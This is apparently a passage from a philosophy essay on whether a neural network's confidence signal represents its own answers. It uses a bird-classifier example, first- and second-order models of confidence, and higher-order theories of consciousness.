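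A defender of that reading could say that many signs work this way. The word "here" refers to different places on different occasions, but its rule of use stays the same. The rule for "high", however, would be that it represents that the bird belongs to whichever species the network named. So the reading avoids metarepresentation in each case only by using a rule that refers to the network's answer.

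One could also treat the answer and "high" as a single complex sign. "Wren" with "high" would mean that the bird is a wren, and "wren" with "low" would mean that it might be. "High" would then have no content of its own and would work more like a firm tone of voice. This is plausible if the two always occur together and one component reads both, but less so for the bird classifier's gate, which reads only "high" or "low". The gate would work the same way if the developer replaced every species name with a code or trained the network on 50 more species.

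Shea's account of the brain's register for number supports the same conclusion. The register represents number whatever a person is counting. By analogy, "high" always represents that the answer is right, and the network's label keeps track of which answer it is. However, number is a property of things in the world, so the analogy supports only the claim that "high" has the same content each time. That content is metarepresentational because rightness is a property of the answers.

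The conclusion depends on there being several answers. Suppose a simpler device detects wrens and can only answer "wren". Then "the answer is right" and "the bird is a wren" are true of the same photographs, and the bird explains the gate's success at least as simply as the answer does. A high number from the device is probably just a strong "wren" signal. With a second species, the two explanations differ, because answering "robin" for a robin now earns a point too.

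### One body of evidence or two

Psychologists draw a related distinction between first-order and second-order computation of confidence, which Fleming and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw set out in a 2017 article. In a first-order model, the system uses the same evidence to choose an answer and to rate it. In a second-order model, the part that rates the answer has evidence that overlaps with the evidence behind the choice but is not identical to it, and it also takes into account which answer the system gave.

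Suppose a network identifies birds using a measurement that averages 1 for marsh tits and −1 for willow tits, with a random error of standard deviation 1, and that the two species are equally common. The network answers "marsh tit" whenever the measurement is above 0, so it is right 84% of the time. If the confidence signal uses the same measurement, a first-order model applies. The measurement always favors the answer at least slightly, so the signal can never put the chance that the answer is right below 50%.

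Now suppose the head receives the network's answer but not its measurement, and has a separate measurement of its own with an independent error. The head's measurement is −1.2, which by itself makes a willow tit about 11 times as likely as a marsh tit. But an answer of "marsh tit" is about 5.3 times as likely for a marsh tit as for a willow tit. The probability that the network was right is therefore 32% if it answered "marsh tit" and 98% if it answered "willow tit". The head's own evidence about the bird is the same in both cases, so its two outputs differ because the answers differ.

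A second-order signal can therefore detect the system's own errors. This is a reason to think that when the language model marked some of its own trivia answers as wrong, its ratings did not just reflect how strongly it had preferred those answers. It also better supports the step about a separate signal, because the rating no longer depends only on the strength of the first-order evidence.

How a signal is computed does not by itself determine what it represents. A gate would earn points from right answers whether the signal came from a first-order or a second-order computation, so on Millikan's theory both signals represent that the answer is right. If someone used a second-order signal only to select unfamiliar photographs, its content would not be about the answer. A second-order computation uses information about the system's own answer, but it produces a metarepresentation only if the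 resulting signal is about that answer.

### What this means for higher-order theories of consciousness

The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious only if one is aware of being in it. Higher-order theories explain this awareness as a representation of the state. On these theories, someone who consciously sees red has a visual state that represents red and also a representation of being in that state. Without the higher-order representation, a person could still respond to red things but would not consciously experience them. Whether a confidence signal could be such a representation therefore depends partly on what determines its content.

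The correlation view attributes higher-order content too easily. Internal causes usually correlate best with a signal, so almost any late state in a network would count as representing an earlier one. The view also makes this content too easy to lose, since a chance correlation in the environment, like the one between wrens and brambles, can remove it. In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga argue that, together with a higher-order theory of consciousness, this implies that a person could stop having conscious experiences of red just because something else came to correlate with red things. They find this extremely implausible.

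The other accounts give different verdicts on the bird classifier's signal:

- On the training view, a head trained on right/wrong labels has a content about the network's answer or state, whereas a head trained on familiarity labels has a content about the photograph.
- On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the signal represents the network's own state only if something like the rerun routine uses it.
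- On Egan's view, a theorist can choose a gloss that mentions the network's state. This seems the wrong kind of fact for a theory of consciousness, because how a scientist describes a person should not affect whether the person is conscious.

A signal about the system's own state may also carry too little information about that state. On Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order state is a thought that one is in a particular state, such as seeing red. A signal of "high" is the same for a red bird and a green one, so it cannot specify which state the system is in. A number between 0 and 1 distinguishes more degrees of confidence but not more kinds of state. A defender of scalar signals could reply that the signal refers to whatever state is active, as the word "this" does, and that the state supplies the color.

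This reply does not fit Rosenthal's theory well. The theory allows a higher-order thought to misrepresent the state it is about. Someone whose visual state represents green could have the thought that they are seeing red, and it would seem to them that they are. A signal that only points to a state cannot misrepresent which color the state represents. Rosenthal has also argued that metacognition has little in common with the higher-order representations behind consciousness, so on this view a signal about the system's answer would not be enough for consciousness.

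Other higher-order theories come closer to requiring one dimension. Sebastián and Artiga describe a model by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau in which metacognition works as a filter. The visual state for red gives rise to a higher-order representation only if something red is likely enough to have caused that state. Much like the gate, the filter applies a threshold to a single quantity. On their description, though, the filter passes a representation of seeing red in particular, so the scalar determines whether a higher-order representation occurs but does not provide its content.

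Higher-order theorists also disagree about whether the higher-order state is like a belief or like a perception. Believing that one is seeing red seems to require a concept of seeing, which no confidence signal supplies. A perception-like state might not require one, and Proust's work on procedural metacognition suggests that monitoring can occur without such concepts. A scalar confidence signal is therefore a more plausible candidate for the higher-order state on the perceptual versions, though these usually still require that state to distinguish seeing red from seeing green.
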